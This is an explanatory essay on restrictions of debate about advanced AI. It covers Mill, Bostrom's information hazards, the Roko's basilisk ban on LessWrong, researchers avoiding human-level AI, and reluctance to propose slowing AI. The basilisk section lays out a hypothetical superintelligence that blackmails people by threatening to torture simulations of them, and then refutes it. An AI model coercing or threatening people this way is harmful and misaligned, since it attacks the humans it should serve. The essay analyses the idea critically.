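# Taboos on discussing advanced AI: the arguments for and against restricting debate

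## What it means to put a subject off-limits

People debating advanced artificial intelligence have several times asked others to stop raising a subject altogether. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the web forum LessWrong, deleted a thread about a thought experiment and then, according to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, banned the topic there for several years. In 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which Price and Connelly (2023) quoted and objected to in *Nature and the Machines*.

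These two acts both aimed to stop a discussion, but they have little else in common. Yudkowsky controlled the site, could remove what people wrote there, and acted under a policy against spreading potentially harmful information. *Nature*'s editors could not control what anyone said outside the journal. They thought that talk of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, was getting in the way of work on harms AI already causes.

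A restriction on debate is any taboo, editorial decision, forum rule, contract, funding condition or law that discourages or forbids discussing a subject. A taboo is an informal rule against raising a subject, which people enforce through ridicule, lost standing or exclusion rather than through the law.

### What people withhold, and by what means

A taboo can cover technical instructions, a hypothesis, a policy proposal, a word or a tone, and its effect on debate depends heavily on which. Biologists can argue about whether a virus threatens the public without publishing instructions for making it. If people cannot raise the hypothesis that AI could drive humanity extinct, they cannot debate it at all. If they cannot discuss a proposal, such as slowing AI development, they may still agree that a problem exists but never compare the remedies. People can usually get around a rule against a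 word by using a synonym, and under a rule about tone they can still make a claim if they make it mildly.

The means vary as well. Ridicule lowers a speaker's standing among peers. Editors can reject articles on a subject or write against it, and forum owners can delete posts and expel members. An employer can require silence by contract, for instance through a non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Funders can attach conditions to grants. Governments can punish speech afterwards or prohibit publication in advance by order, which lawyers call prior restraint.

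*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "hard" from "soft" censorship. Censorship is hard when an authority uses its power to stop an idea from spreading. It is soft when people use or threaten social punishment, such as ostracism, public shaming, or double standards in hiring and funding. By these definitions, a court order and a deleted thread are hard censorship, while ridicule is soft. Editors can do either, by rejecting a manuscript or by disparaging its subject.

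Soft penalties can be powerful. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought that social stigma silenced more people in the England of his day than the courts did. He argued that stigma is as effective as law against people who depend on others' goodwill for a living, because they can lose that living over an opinion. He had less sympathy for people with secure incomes, who risked only being thought and spoken of badly. Penalties also have a chilling effect, in which people whom nobody has threatened avoid saying permitted things for fear of being penalized. Clark and colleagues report that nearly all US scientists admit to holding back their empirical beliefs at least somewhat, though "somewhat" includes a good deal of ordinary tact.

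Clark and colleagues limit the term "censorship" to obstruction for reasons other than low scientific quality, so a journal that rejects a paper because it is weak has not censored anyone. This distinction is hard to apply because a gatekeeper can nearly always find a flaw. They cite a study by Ceci and others, which found that ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them unevenly. Researchers whose work deserved rejection also sometimes sincerely believe that they were censored. A single decision therefore proves little, and the important test is whether the same gatekeeper holds uncontroversial work to the same standard.

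### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for dangerous speech comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm.

Some information does harm when a malicious person uses it. A burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it comes home can rob it more easily, and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen could help someone start an epidemic. Other information can do harm even when nobody intends it. Bostrom points out that people behave more honestly when they believe that corruption around them is rare, so accurate news that it is common could make it more common. He also cites several studies that link press coverage of prominent suicides to copycat suicides. The natural defence against malicious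 users is to limit who gets the information. Where there is no such user, there may be better options. Bostrom mentions supplying the missing part when partial information misleads people, and choosing a safer format or context.

Bostrom also classified hazards by what the speaker passes on, and much of his scheme matches the list of things people withhold. Specific instructions or sequences create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without details, since just knowing that a fission bomb is possible would help a capable team build one. Drawing attention to something already published can create an attention hazard, because an adversary has countless ways of doing damage and a public discussion of the worst ones shortens the search. An evocation hazard comes from vivid language that sets off a reaction dry prose would not, and it is the closest the scheme comes to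 an argument about tone. Policy proposals fit awkwardly, because a recommendation is not accurate or inaccurate in the way a genetic sequence is.

Another entry, the signalling hazard, concerns the speaker's reputation. Some subjects attract cranks, and serious academics may avoid them for fear of looking like cranks. Bostrom notes that individual researchers' reputations can suffer unfairly, and that society can lose good work on an important question because the most capable people avoid it.

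The definition covers only true information. Bostrom set aside the harm that false information does, on the ground that many of its forms are obvious. Someone who wants to suppress a claim because it is false therefore cannot appeal to information hazards for support, and has to show that the claim is false, that believing it does damage, and that silence would work better than rebuttal. People arguing about AI often conflate the two cases by calling an idea both baseless and dangerous. It may be both, but each charge needs its own evidence, and a baseless idea is of little use to a malicious reader.

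Bostrom did not offer his catalogue as a case for secrecy. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are or to weigh them against the benefits of information, and he wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He also suggested that the strongest reason for near-absolute freedom of speech might itself be an information hazard, because norms of truthful reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions could wear them away.

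### Mill's argument for hearing opinions thought wrong

Mill's defence of open discussion proceeds by cases, according to how much truth the unwelcome opinion contains.

The first possibility is that the silenced opinion is true. Those who silence it deny this, but they may be mistaken, and they are deciding the question for everyone else. Mill called this an assumption of infallibility. He considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be free to suppress doctrines they honestly think harmful. He replied that people are entitled to act on a belief because others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. Anyone who assumes a belief is true in order to prevent its refutation removes the only ground for trusting it.

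Suppose next that the opinion is mostly wrong. It may still contain part of the truth, and because the prevailing view seldom contains all of it, the missing part can emerge only when people debate the two. Suppose finally that the opinion is entirely wrong and the accepted view entirely right. People who never hear the accepted view challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it, and will eventually stop understanding what it means. Mill called such a belief a "dead dogma" and warned that people tend to abandon it at the first plausible objection, which they usually hear sooner or later.

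Most of those who have wanted silence about some part of the AI debate appeal to harm more than to falsehood. Mill anticipated this argument and thought it changed very little. Whether an opinion is useful or harmful is itself a matter of opinion, "as disputable, as open to discussion" as the opinion's truth, so a censor who appeals to harm still claims to be an infallible judge, of harm instead of truth. The two questions are also hard to separate, because whether people ought to believe something depends partly on whether it is true. Mill's hardest example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered perhaps the wisest ruler of the ancient world. Despite his intelligence, Marcus made the error of persecuting the Christians, out of a sincere fear that their religion would dissolve the bonds holding society together.

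Mill was suspicious of rules about tone too. He observed that people take offence whenever an attack on their view is powerful, and that they demand moderation from dissenters while forgiving abuse from the majority.

Mill did allow an exception. A newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who delivers the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, because there it becomes what he called a "positive instigation" to a harmful act. The exception limits the circumstances in which people may express an opinion, but they remain free to hold it and to publish it elsewhere.

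Mill's argument protects claims, proposals and worries, all of which discussion can correct. It applies much less strongly to working instructions for a weapon, because instructions are not opinions and debating them does not stop anyone from using them. Mill and Bostrom therefore conflict less than they first appear to, since Mill was writing about doctrines and the clearest information hazards are data. The difficult cases fall between the two, where a bare idea or a few well-chosen hints might be enough to help someone do damage.

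Bostrom and Mill differ on whether suppression works. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Mill dismissed the idea that truth always defeats persecution as a "pleasant falsehood". By his count, the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Both can be right, because failed suppression is famous more or less by definition, while successful suppression leaves few traces. A list of well-known cases will therefore make backfiring look more common than it is.

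### When a taboo is ideological

People often use "ideological" as an insult for taboos they dislike, so the word needs a clear definition. A taboo is ideological if it protects a group's commitments and the group does not revise it when someone tests the harm that supposedly justifies it. Both conditions are necessary, because a rule that suits a group's politics may also prevent a real harm, and a rule may persist through inertia after the evidence no longer supports it.

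Mill described a rule that meets both conditions. English courts of his time refused the testimony of anyone who did not profess belief in God and an afterlife, on the theory that such people would lie under oath. But an atheist willing to lie could profess belief and testify, so the rule excluded only atheists honest enough to admit their disbelief. The courts kept the rule even though it defeated its own purpose. Mill concluded that such a rule could survive only as "a badge of hatred".

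The test is harder to apply when nobody has checked the harm at all, which Clark and colleagues say is the usual state of affairs: until someone measures the costs and benefits of censoring science, the two sides can only trade values and intuitions. They also argue that scientists who censor are often trying to protect other people, so a good motive settles nothing either way. An unchecked taboo is unproven, which is a milder charge than ideological. And some claimed harms are too grave to test by letting them happen. In those cases one can still ask the defenders of the taboo what evidence would lead them to drop it, and be wary if they have no answer. (Bostrom's own term "ideological hazard" means something else, namely the risk that true information misleads people by combining with false beliefs they already hold.)

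### The harms claimed, and what to ask

In the disputes over AI, those who wanted a subject dropped have claimed five harms:

- harm to the listener, where merely hearing an idea endangers the person who hears it;
- misuse, where a malicious reader uses the information to hurt others;
- distraction, where one worry takes concern or resources away from another;
- self-fulfilment, where describing a bad outcome makes that outcome more likely;
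- provoking violence, where alarming words move someone to attack a person or a company.

The most common objection to talk of existential risk is the distraction hypothesis, which holds that such talk draws concern or resources away from immediate harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, published in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter argued that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI affects today. Because the hypothesis is about how attention and money move, researchers can check it.

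Only some of the five harms depend on whether what people say is true. Misuse generally does, because instructions that don't work are of little use to an attacker. But a false warning can distract the public or provoke violence as much as a true one, so people can argue for silence on those grounds without settling whether the warning is justified. They do have to settle it if they want to weigh the downsides of silence.

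The same questions therefore apply to every case. Did people have to avoid giving instructions, stating a hypothesis, making a proposal, using a word, or only taking a certain tone? Who wanted them to avoid it, and what power did they have over the speakers? What happened to those who spoke anyway? What harm was the silence meant to prevent, and did anyone find out whether it did? Which errors went uncorrected because of the silence, which remedies did nobody compare, and which researchers moved to safer subjects?

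## The LessWrong ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, 2010–2015

Few people have claimed that an idea about AI could endanger whoever hears it. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted to LessWrong in July 2010. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of it on the site for five years. The basilisk of legend kills with a glance, and in 1988 the science fiction writer David Langford used the name for a fictional image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

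### How the threat was supposed to work

Roko began with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He assumed that its makers had succeeded in designing it to want what humanity would want on reflection, a goal Yudkowsky had named "coherent extrapolated volition". It would save lives every day it ran, so it would have good reason to wish it had existed sooner.

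A future AI could not go back in time to speed up its own creation, but people living before it could try to predict what it would do. If they expected it to punish anyone who foresaw it and held back, some would do more to help. Roko therefore suggested that the AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. If those people had died by then, it could torment simulated copies of them, which would frighten anyone who believes an exact copy of them would be them.

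A threat like this can only influence someone who has thought of it, so the system would gain nothing by punishing people who had never heard the argument. Roko thought it would single out those who had. Reading the post was therefore supposed to be dangerous. Unlike in ordinary blackmail, nobody has to deliver the threat, because the reader supplies it by imagining the blackmailer in enough detail.

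The obvious objection is that punishment gains the system nothing, because the past is fixed by the time it can punish anyone. Roko's answer drew on a real dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. LessWrong illustrates the dispute with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, a player should consider only what the choice will cause. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow the theory both defect and get $1 each. Under the same theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy of themselves, although the two will inevitably choose alike and could have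 had $10 each by cooperating.

Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others may be running or predicting the same reasoning. Two such agents who know this about each other can cooperate even if they live centuries apart. Roko noticed that they might also be able to threaten each other. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's code, so she knows this before he exists, and if she is certain that he will exist one day, she has a reason to pay. Bob has a reason to carry out his threats, because Alice would not have paid if his code had shown that he wouldn't.

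Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, and in the comments he proposed replacing Yudkowsky's goal with one under which the AI could not use such threats. Many later accounts reversed his conclusion and presented the argument as a demand for donations.

### The deletion and Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky replied in the thread, partly in capitals, and called Roko an idiot. He wrote that such blackmailers would have a motive to act only if people thought about them in detail, and that people should ignore all blackmail of this kind. He said he was banning the post so that it would not give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out the blackmail. But he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them in such detail knew enough to do it, and he wasn't sure that he did himself.

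After removing the thread about Roko's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky left a notice, which is reproduced on RationalWiki, a volunteer-run site hostile to LessWrong. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which would justify removal even if everything in it was false. Moderators deleted later discussions, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". Roko removed his own posts and left. One user protested in *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*, claiming to have raised existential risk by 0.0001% in retaliation for a deleted post. The ban ended in October 2015, when LessWrong published its own explanation.

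By then Yudkowsky had explained his reasons more fully on Reddit. He wrote that he had never believed an AI built to carry out humanity's considered wishes would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea. He was shocked that Roko apparently did believe it, or something close to it, and had posted it on the public internet anyway. Yudkowsky also feared that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no benefit to readers that would justify the risk. He compared posting the idea to the behaviour of the villains in Langford's story, who paint the deadly image on walls.

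Yudkowsky was defending his own conduct after years of mockery when he gave the later account, so it deserves some suspicion. His original comment supports part of it, because he had already expressed doubts in 2010 about whether the threat could work. But he also called Roko's idea "a genuinely dangerous thought" in that comment, so readers had some basis for thinking he believed the argument.

### Whether the danger justified a ban

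Under causal decision theory, the threat fails immediately because punishment cannot change the past. Theories like Yudkowsky's do not rule it out so quickly, but under them the threat works only if each agent knows a great deal about the other. Alice had Bob's code, but nobody has the code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even on purpose. Also, if the victim cannot check what the blackmailer does, the blackmailer does best to let the victim believe the threat and then not carry it out.

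People can also refuse to give in to the threat. Threatening someone who reliably ignores threats achieves nothing, and a system able to predict people that well would predict this too. LessWrong concedes that nobody has formally proved that a rational agent can always protect itself in this way. Even without a proof, an AI that punishes people for helping its rival is as easy to imagine as one that punishes them for failing to help, a point that RationalWiki says Yudkowsky made in the original thread. People therefore have no grounds for obeying one over the other.

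Defenders of caution can accept all of this and still support the ban. They argue that refutations sometimes contain mistakes, and that if this one does, people who read the post will suffer for it, while nobody gains from reading it. Yudkowsky went further, holding that experts should not even explain why a suspected hazard fails, in case someone found a way to make it work.

The weak part of this defence is the claim that nobody gains from the discussion. Roko was criticizing a proposed design for advanced AI, and if a design would lead a system to torture people, its designers need to know. Frightened readers also gain from hearing why the threat fails, which Yudkowsky's rule prevents. A huge number of ideas might have some unknown version that is harmful, and a ban on discussing the evidence makes it hard for anyone to show that the fear was mistaken.

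There is little evidence for the more cynical explanation that Yudkowsky was suppressing criticism of his own proposal. Most commenters had rejected Roko's argument before the thread disappeared, so the proposal hardly needed protecting, and Yudkowsky said he considered the part about his proposal a red herring.

### Reports of distressed readers

The original evidence of harm was a single case. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had worried about the scenario to the point of "terrible nightmares" and wished to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky's deletion notice referred to "at least some readers", but gave no number or details. By 2014, the magazine *Slate* was reporting that several LessWrong users had had nightmares and that Roko had brought them to the point of breakdown. Later pieces, including the blog post *I probably should have worked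 in a Matrix reference*, reuse *Slate*'s sentence without any sign of a new witness.

A few months after leaving LessWrong, Roko wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", although he put the probability of the danger at about one in 500. RationalWiki's editors say that distressed LessWrong readers emailed them for help because LessWrong would not discuss the subject. The editors don't say how many did, and they had an interest in making LessWrong look bad. Still, they wrote a long section to reassure such readers, which suggests that they received at least some emails.

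The only figures on how many people the basilisk worried come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former users. Of the 1,606 people who answered the question, 142 (8.8%) said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, another 189 (11.8%) said they had, but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The respondents chose to take part, and the question covered any anxiety at all, however brief or mild. Because the survey came six years after the deletion, it also can't separate the effect of the idea from the effect of learning that a respected figure had banned it.

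It seems likely that Roko's basilisk upset a small number of people, a few of them badly, and that accounts of breakdowns are exaggerated. The ban probably didn't help the most anxious readers. The deleted threads consisted largely of counterarguments, which people still frightened by Roko's post could no longer read.

### How the ban made the idea famous

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, inferring from Yudkowsky's reaction that people there accepted the argument. The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years because the people who could have corrected it could not discuss the subject on their own site. RationalWiki's editors at first mistook Roko's attack on Yudkowsky's programme for support, and the mistake spread. According to *Where can I read about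 the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), RationalWiki ranked so high in Google's results that anyone looking up LessWrong found the story, and journalists made sure to mention it. When the webcomic *xkcd* alluded to the basilisk in 2014, a user in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* remarked that Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning of it from RationalWiki after censoring discussion for years. The idea later reached people with no interest in decision theory when a joke about it brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together, as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* recounts.

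People call this the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture of the California coast that showed her house. The picture had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her own lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the website hosting it in the following month.

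RationalWiki, which has no reason to flatter LessWrong, says that similarly far-fetched posts often appeared on the site and that users just voted them down and ignored them. That makes it more likely that the ban and Yudkowsky's fury were what drew attention to the basilisk. This can't be tested, however, and the story of a vengeful machine god has its own appeal. One participant in *Another "LessWrongers are crazy" article* suspected that the basilisk would have become about as well known without the ban, with less complaint about censorship and more ridicule of what LessWrong's users believed. The attention also built slowly, as the name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011 but began to show up in Google's search trends only in late 2012.

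### When censorship backfires and when it works

William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found a backfire on a much larger scale in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). China's government blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts compared millions of actions by Chinese social media users before and after the block. Many people lost Instagram, but millions of others installed virtual private networks, which get around such blocks and also let them open sites the government had blocked for years. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, and users who had shown little interest in politics began following activists and reading forbidden political pages on Wikipedia. The block backfired because it suddenly took away something people were already using and wanted back.

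People often do not look for information they have never had. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, describes an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave some students free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When students were also encouraged to visit those sites, for instance by being paid for correct answers to quizzes about the news there, they read more and continued to do so after the encouragement ended. Without encouragement, most had not known what the sites could offer them. Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that much of China's censorship relies on this tendency, making information slightly harder to find or burying it under other material so that few people notice it or make the effort to find it.

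These findings fit what happened at LessWrong, though a national firewall differs from a web forum in many ways. Yudkowsky removed something that people had already read, many of his readers had the skill and curiosity to find copies, and his angry comment suggested that it was worth finding. If he had taken the post down quietly and written to Roko privately, the basilisk might have been forgotten like other odd posts. But users cannot challenge a decision they don't know about. LessWrong eventually chose a more open method. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, a later post arguing for a new version of the threat, opens with a warning that it may distress readers and a suggestion that anxious ones come back to it later.

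## Human-level AI and slowing AI down as subjects professionals avoided

Until the 2010s, many computer scientists avoided discussing human-level AI and the dangers it might bring. Human-level AI, now often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Later, many of those most worried about these dangers avoided proposing that anyone slow AI down. Unlike Yudkowsky's ban, these habits had no specific date and no moderator enforcing them, so most of the evidence comes from people's recollections, and some of their colleagues deny that there was a taboo.

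### Why computer scientists kept away from human-level AI

The founders of the field talked freely about human-level AI. Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind (quoted in Nilsson, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, 2010). Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on robots for decades, saw this ambition become unfashionable. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors asked what exactly his robot would do, and his answer that it would be general-purpose seldom satisfied them. His 1995 article "Eye on the Prize" urged his colleagues to put more effort into general intelligence alongside their specialized tools.

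Nilsson blamed reputation as well as money, complaining that concern for "respectability" had a "stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. He said they had moved away from trying to mechanize human intelligence and towards programs that assist human thinking. Bostrom quoted the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Santilli reproduces it on a personal website. Bostrom added that other founders of the field, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, had made similar complaints.

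People who raised the subject often met with disbelief. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told TIME that he used to bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might pose to see how people reacted, and that many found such talk "completely bonkers". In 2011 he nevertheless publicly gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

Discussing AI's dangers drew more hostility than discussing its progress. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists words critics used for such talk, including "pseudoscientific", "technopanic" and "paranoid". It also reports that after a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it, worried about its effect on AI research funding. That is close to a direct request for silence, although Yampolskiy doesn't say who the researchers were or how many there were.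 He is also a partisan who calls his most dismissive opponents "AI risk deniers" and likens them to people who deny climate change, so each side tried to discredit the other.

The researchers Nilsson criticized argued, by his own account, that critics used to mock AI for its showiness, that the field had since made solid progress, and that it should not risk its respectability again. The field's early ambitions gave them reason to worry. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites a claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Some researchers of that period believed that working out how to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought.

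Machine translation had lost a major US funder after its results fell short. The US National Research Council set up a committee to look into the field's slow progress, and in 1966 the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The council, which had spent some $20 million, then ended its support. "Careers were destroyed and research ended," according to *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article.

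Others deny that researchers turned away from human-level AI out of timidity. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that he thought the goal of human-level intelligence had drawn most researchers to AI for its first sixty years, and that they turned to narrower problems because the larger ones were too difficult. Some researchers also argued openly against the goal. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, whose case Nilsson reports, pointed out that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds and that the world already has plenty of human minds. In 2009 a panel convened by AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, reviewed the writings on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. After the review, its members were sceptical of both an explosion and any large-scale loss of control.

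Hayes, Ford and the AAAI panel considered the subject and stated their conclusions, which a strict taboo would have prevented. The testimony supports a milder claim, that an ambitious researcher had little to gain and some standing to lose by dwelling on human-level AI, and more to lose by calling it dangerous. The history of overpromising is a good reason not to announce dates but a much weaker reason to ignore the risks, because asking what would happen if the field succeeded doesn't require promising that it will.

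### The reputation trap

In 2012, the philosopher Huw Price was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn. He told Rees that people regarded some of the issues they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their reputation.

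Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes how the fear of looking like a crank, the source of Bostrom's signalling hazard, can keep researchers away from a subject indefinitely. Respected scientists avoid the subject because of its bad reputation, so they never produce the work that might change that reputation. The people who do study it are already disreputable, so nobody reads their evidence. Price calls this a reputation trap. He suspects there is a second trap around the first, because scientists who cannot examine the subject also cannot find out whether they were right to shun it.

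Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear reactions at close to room temperature, but other laboratories failed to reproduce their results. Price argues that a failure to replicate can justify only a provisional rejection, so later reports of success should have interested physicists. Most physicists would not look at them. When two Swedish physicists wrote a paper proposing a mechanism, a journal declined to send it for review, and they said a preprint server had also rejected it.

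Many readers will think the physicists were right, and Price concedes that far more fringe ideas have failed than triumphed. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a reactor that an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have built, but no demonstration of cold fusion has yet convinced most physicists. His argument for investigating such ideas anyway rests on the harm that wrongly dismissing one could do. When doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, patients waited longer for better treatment. If scientists wrongly dismiss a warning about a catastrophe, they may have no chance to correct the error. That justifies examining a disreputable risk, though it doesn't make the risk more likely to be real.

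Researchers in other fields describe similar pressures. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious US university departments in seven fields, including neuroscience, sociology, genetics and computer science. The interviewees felt more affected by informal constraints than by laws and official guidelines. Some had learned of an unspoken rule only when activists, journalists, politicians or their own peers objected to work that broke it. Kempner and her colleagues chose the fields to find a range of experiences, so the interviews can't show how common such constraints are. They do suggest that taboos are hard to document because people who stay well within the limits may never learn where those limits are.

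Price and his co-founders tried to counter the trap by lending the subject their own standing and Cambridge's, which he describes as a "reputational counterweight". Others did much the same, and by 2021 Yampolskiy could cite research centres at several leading universities and open letters signed by thousands of people in the field. But AI systems had also improved a great deal in the meantime, which alone would have made human-level AI sound less fanciful, so it is hard to say how much the prestige of these people and institutions contributed.

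### Why people worried about AI did not propose slowing it down

The people who had done most to make AI risk respectable rarely discussed persuading leading AI researchers to stop. In *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, published in April 2022, a LessWrong user called lc was surprised to have learned that this idea was "quasi-taboo" among people who devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe. lc pointed out that Israel tries to delay Iran's nuclear programme even though it may not be able to stop it, because each year without an Iranian bomb is worth having. Anyone who expected AI to kill everybody, lc argued, should value delay at least as much. As a trial, lc had spent about an hour arguing politely with members of EleutherAI, a group that released language models openly, and thought the conversation had done some good.

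Commenters disagreed about whether there was a taboo. One had been discussing the idea with various people for five years and saw nothing forbidden about it. Another felt inhibited just thinking about it, as if about to ask a stranger an inane question. A third described an unwritten rule against making enemies of powerful groups. lc eventually seems to have accepted that "taboo" was too strong a word for "weird resistance".

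In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that there had been a quasi-taboo, and thought that people had applied a double standard. For years, members of her community had hoped to design a perfectly good superintelligence and met the difficulties with enthusiasm, but when someone suggested asking others not to build a dangerous one, they called the idea hopelessly ambitious and dropped it. She acknowledged that she had seen only one corner of a large community, and that people did discuss some forms of slowing down under other names, such as shifting effort from dangerous to safer research.

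The usual reasons for avoiding the subject were practical. A slowdown would hold back careful developers in the United States, so reckless ones elsewhere might win the race. Coordinating the whole world seemed impossible. Campaigning for a slowdown might also alienate AI developers who were friendly to safety work and whose goodwill might matter later. Talk of slowing AI down also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they quickly stopped thinking about it. Grace answered each of these objections and spent the most effort on the race.

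Grace began with two rivals who each hold ten units of wealth and can either build a weapon or hold back. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that if either player builds, the result may destroy both players' wealth, as an uncontrolled superintelligence might. The table gives one player's expected gain or loss.

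| This player | Rival | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Builds | Holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If destruction is certain, nobody has a reason to build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, building is always better when the chance is below 45% and never better when it is above 90%.

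Grace stressed that the numbers are invented, and that human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction means a loss of 1,000 units instead of ten, two players who trust each other should both hold back once the chance of destruction exceeds about 1%. But a player who is sure that the rival will build should still build unless destruction is at least 90% likely, because in this model a second builder adds no danger. The case for racing therefore depends less on how bad the catastrophe would be than on what each side expects the other to do, and on whether joining in makes the catastrophe more likely.

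In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and let safety research help the rival too. In one case, an uncontrolled AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival put everything into speed. The best choice was still to go as slowly as possible, though these conditions sound like a clear argument for racing. Working on safety gave up any chance of finishing first, but it got the rival halfway to full safety, which was worth more. Grace didn't claim that this was the real situation. She concluded that whether to race depends on numbers nobody knows, so people were wrong to treat the answer as obvious.

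On coordination, Grace replied that people often refrain from things without a treaty or a world government. Almost no country pursues human cloning, though no global agreement brought this about. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. Her examples are good evidence against the view that societies always build whatever they can, but weaker evidence about AI, because few involve a technology that a rival state might use to gain a decisive advantage.

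Grace was sharper about the fear of offending developers. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, had warned that campaigning for regulation would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Others described such campaigning as "defecting" against friends. Grace objected to the word because it implies that asking people not to endanger the world is a betrayal. If safety advocates feared retaliation, she wrote, they should say "we might get punished", which is a statement about power. She also asked who "we" were, since even if safety researchers would lose friends in industry by campaigning, many people outside their circle had an interest in the outcome and no such friends.

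The association with sabotage was the easiest to answer, since most ways of slowing AI are mundane. Grace listed persuading funders, agreeing in advance on when laboratories should pause, and limiting the supply of computing power. lc's comparison of the idea to Israel's campaign against Iran, which included bombing and sabotage, had strengthened the association, even though lc asked only for persuasion and nonviolent resistance.

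Some of the motives Grace came across had little to do with strategy. People who hoped AI would cure ageing did not want to miss the cure by a few years, and others who loved technology disliked sounding like Luddites. She admitted she was unsure whether any particular measure would work, and said her main point was that people should think about slowing AI down.

### Talk of an "AI race" as a hazard

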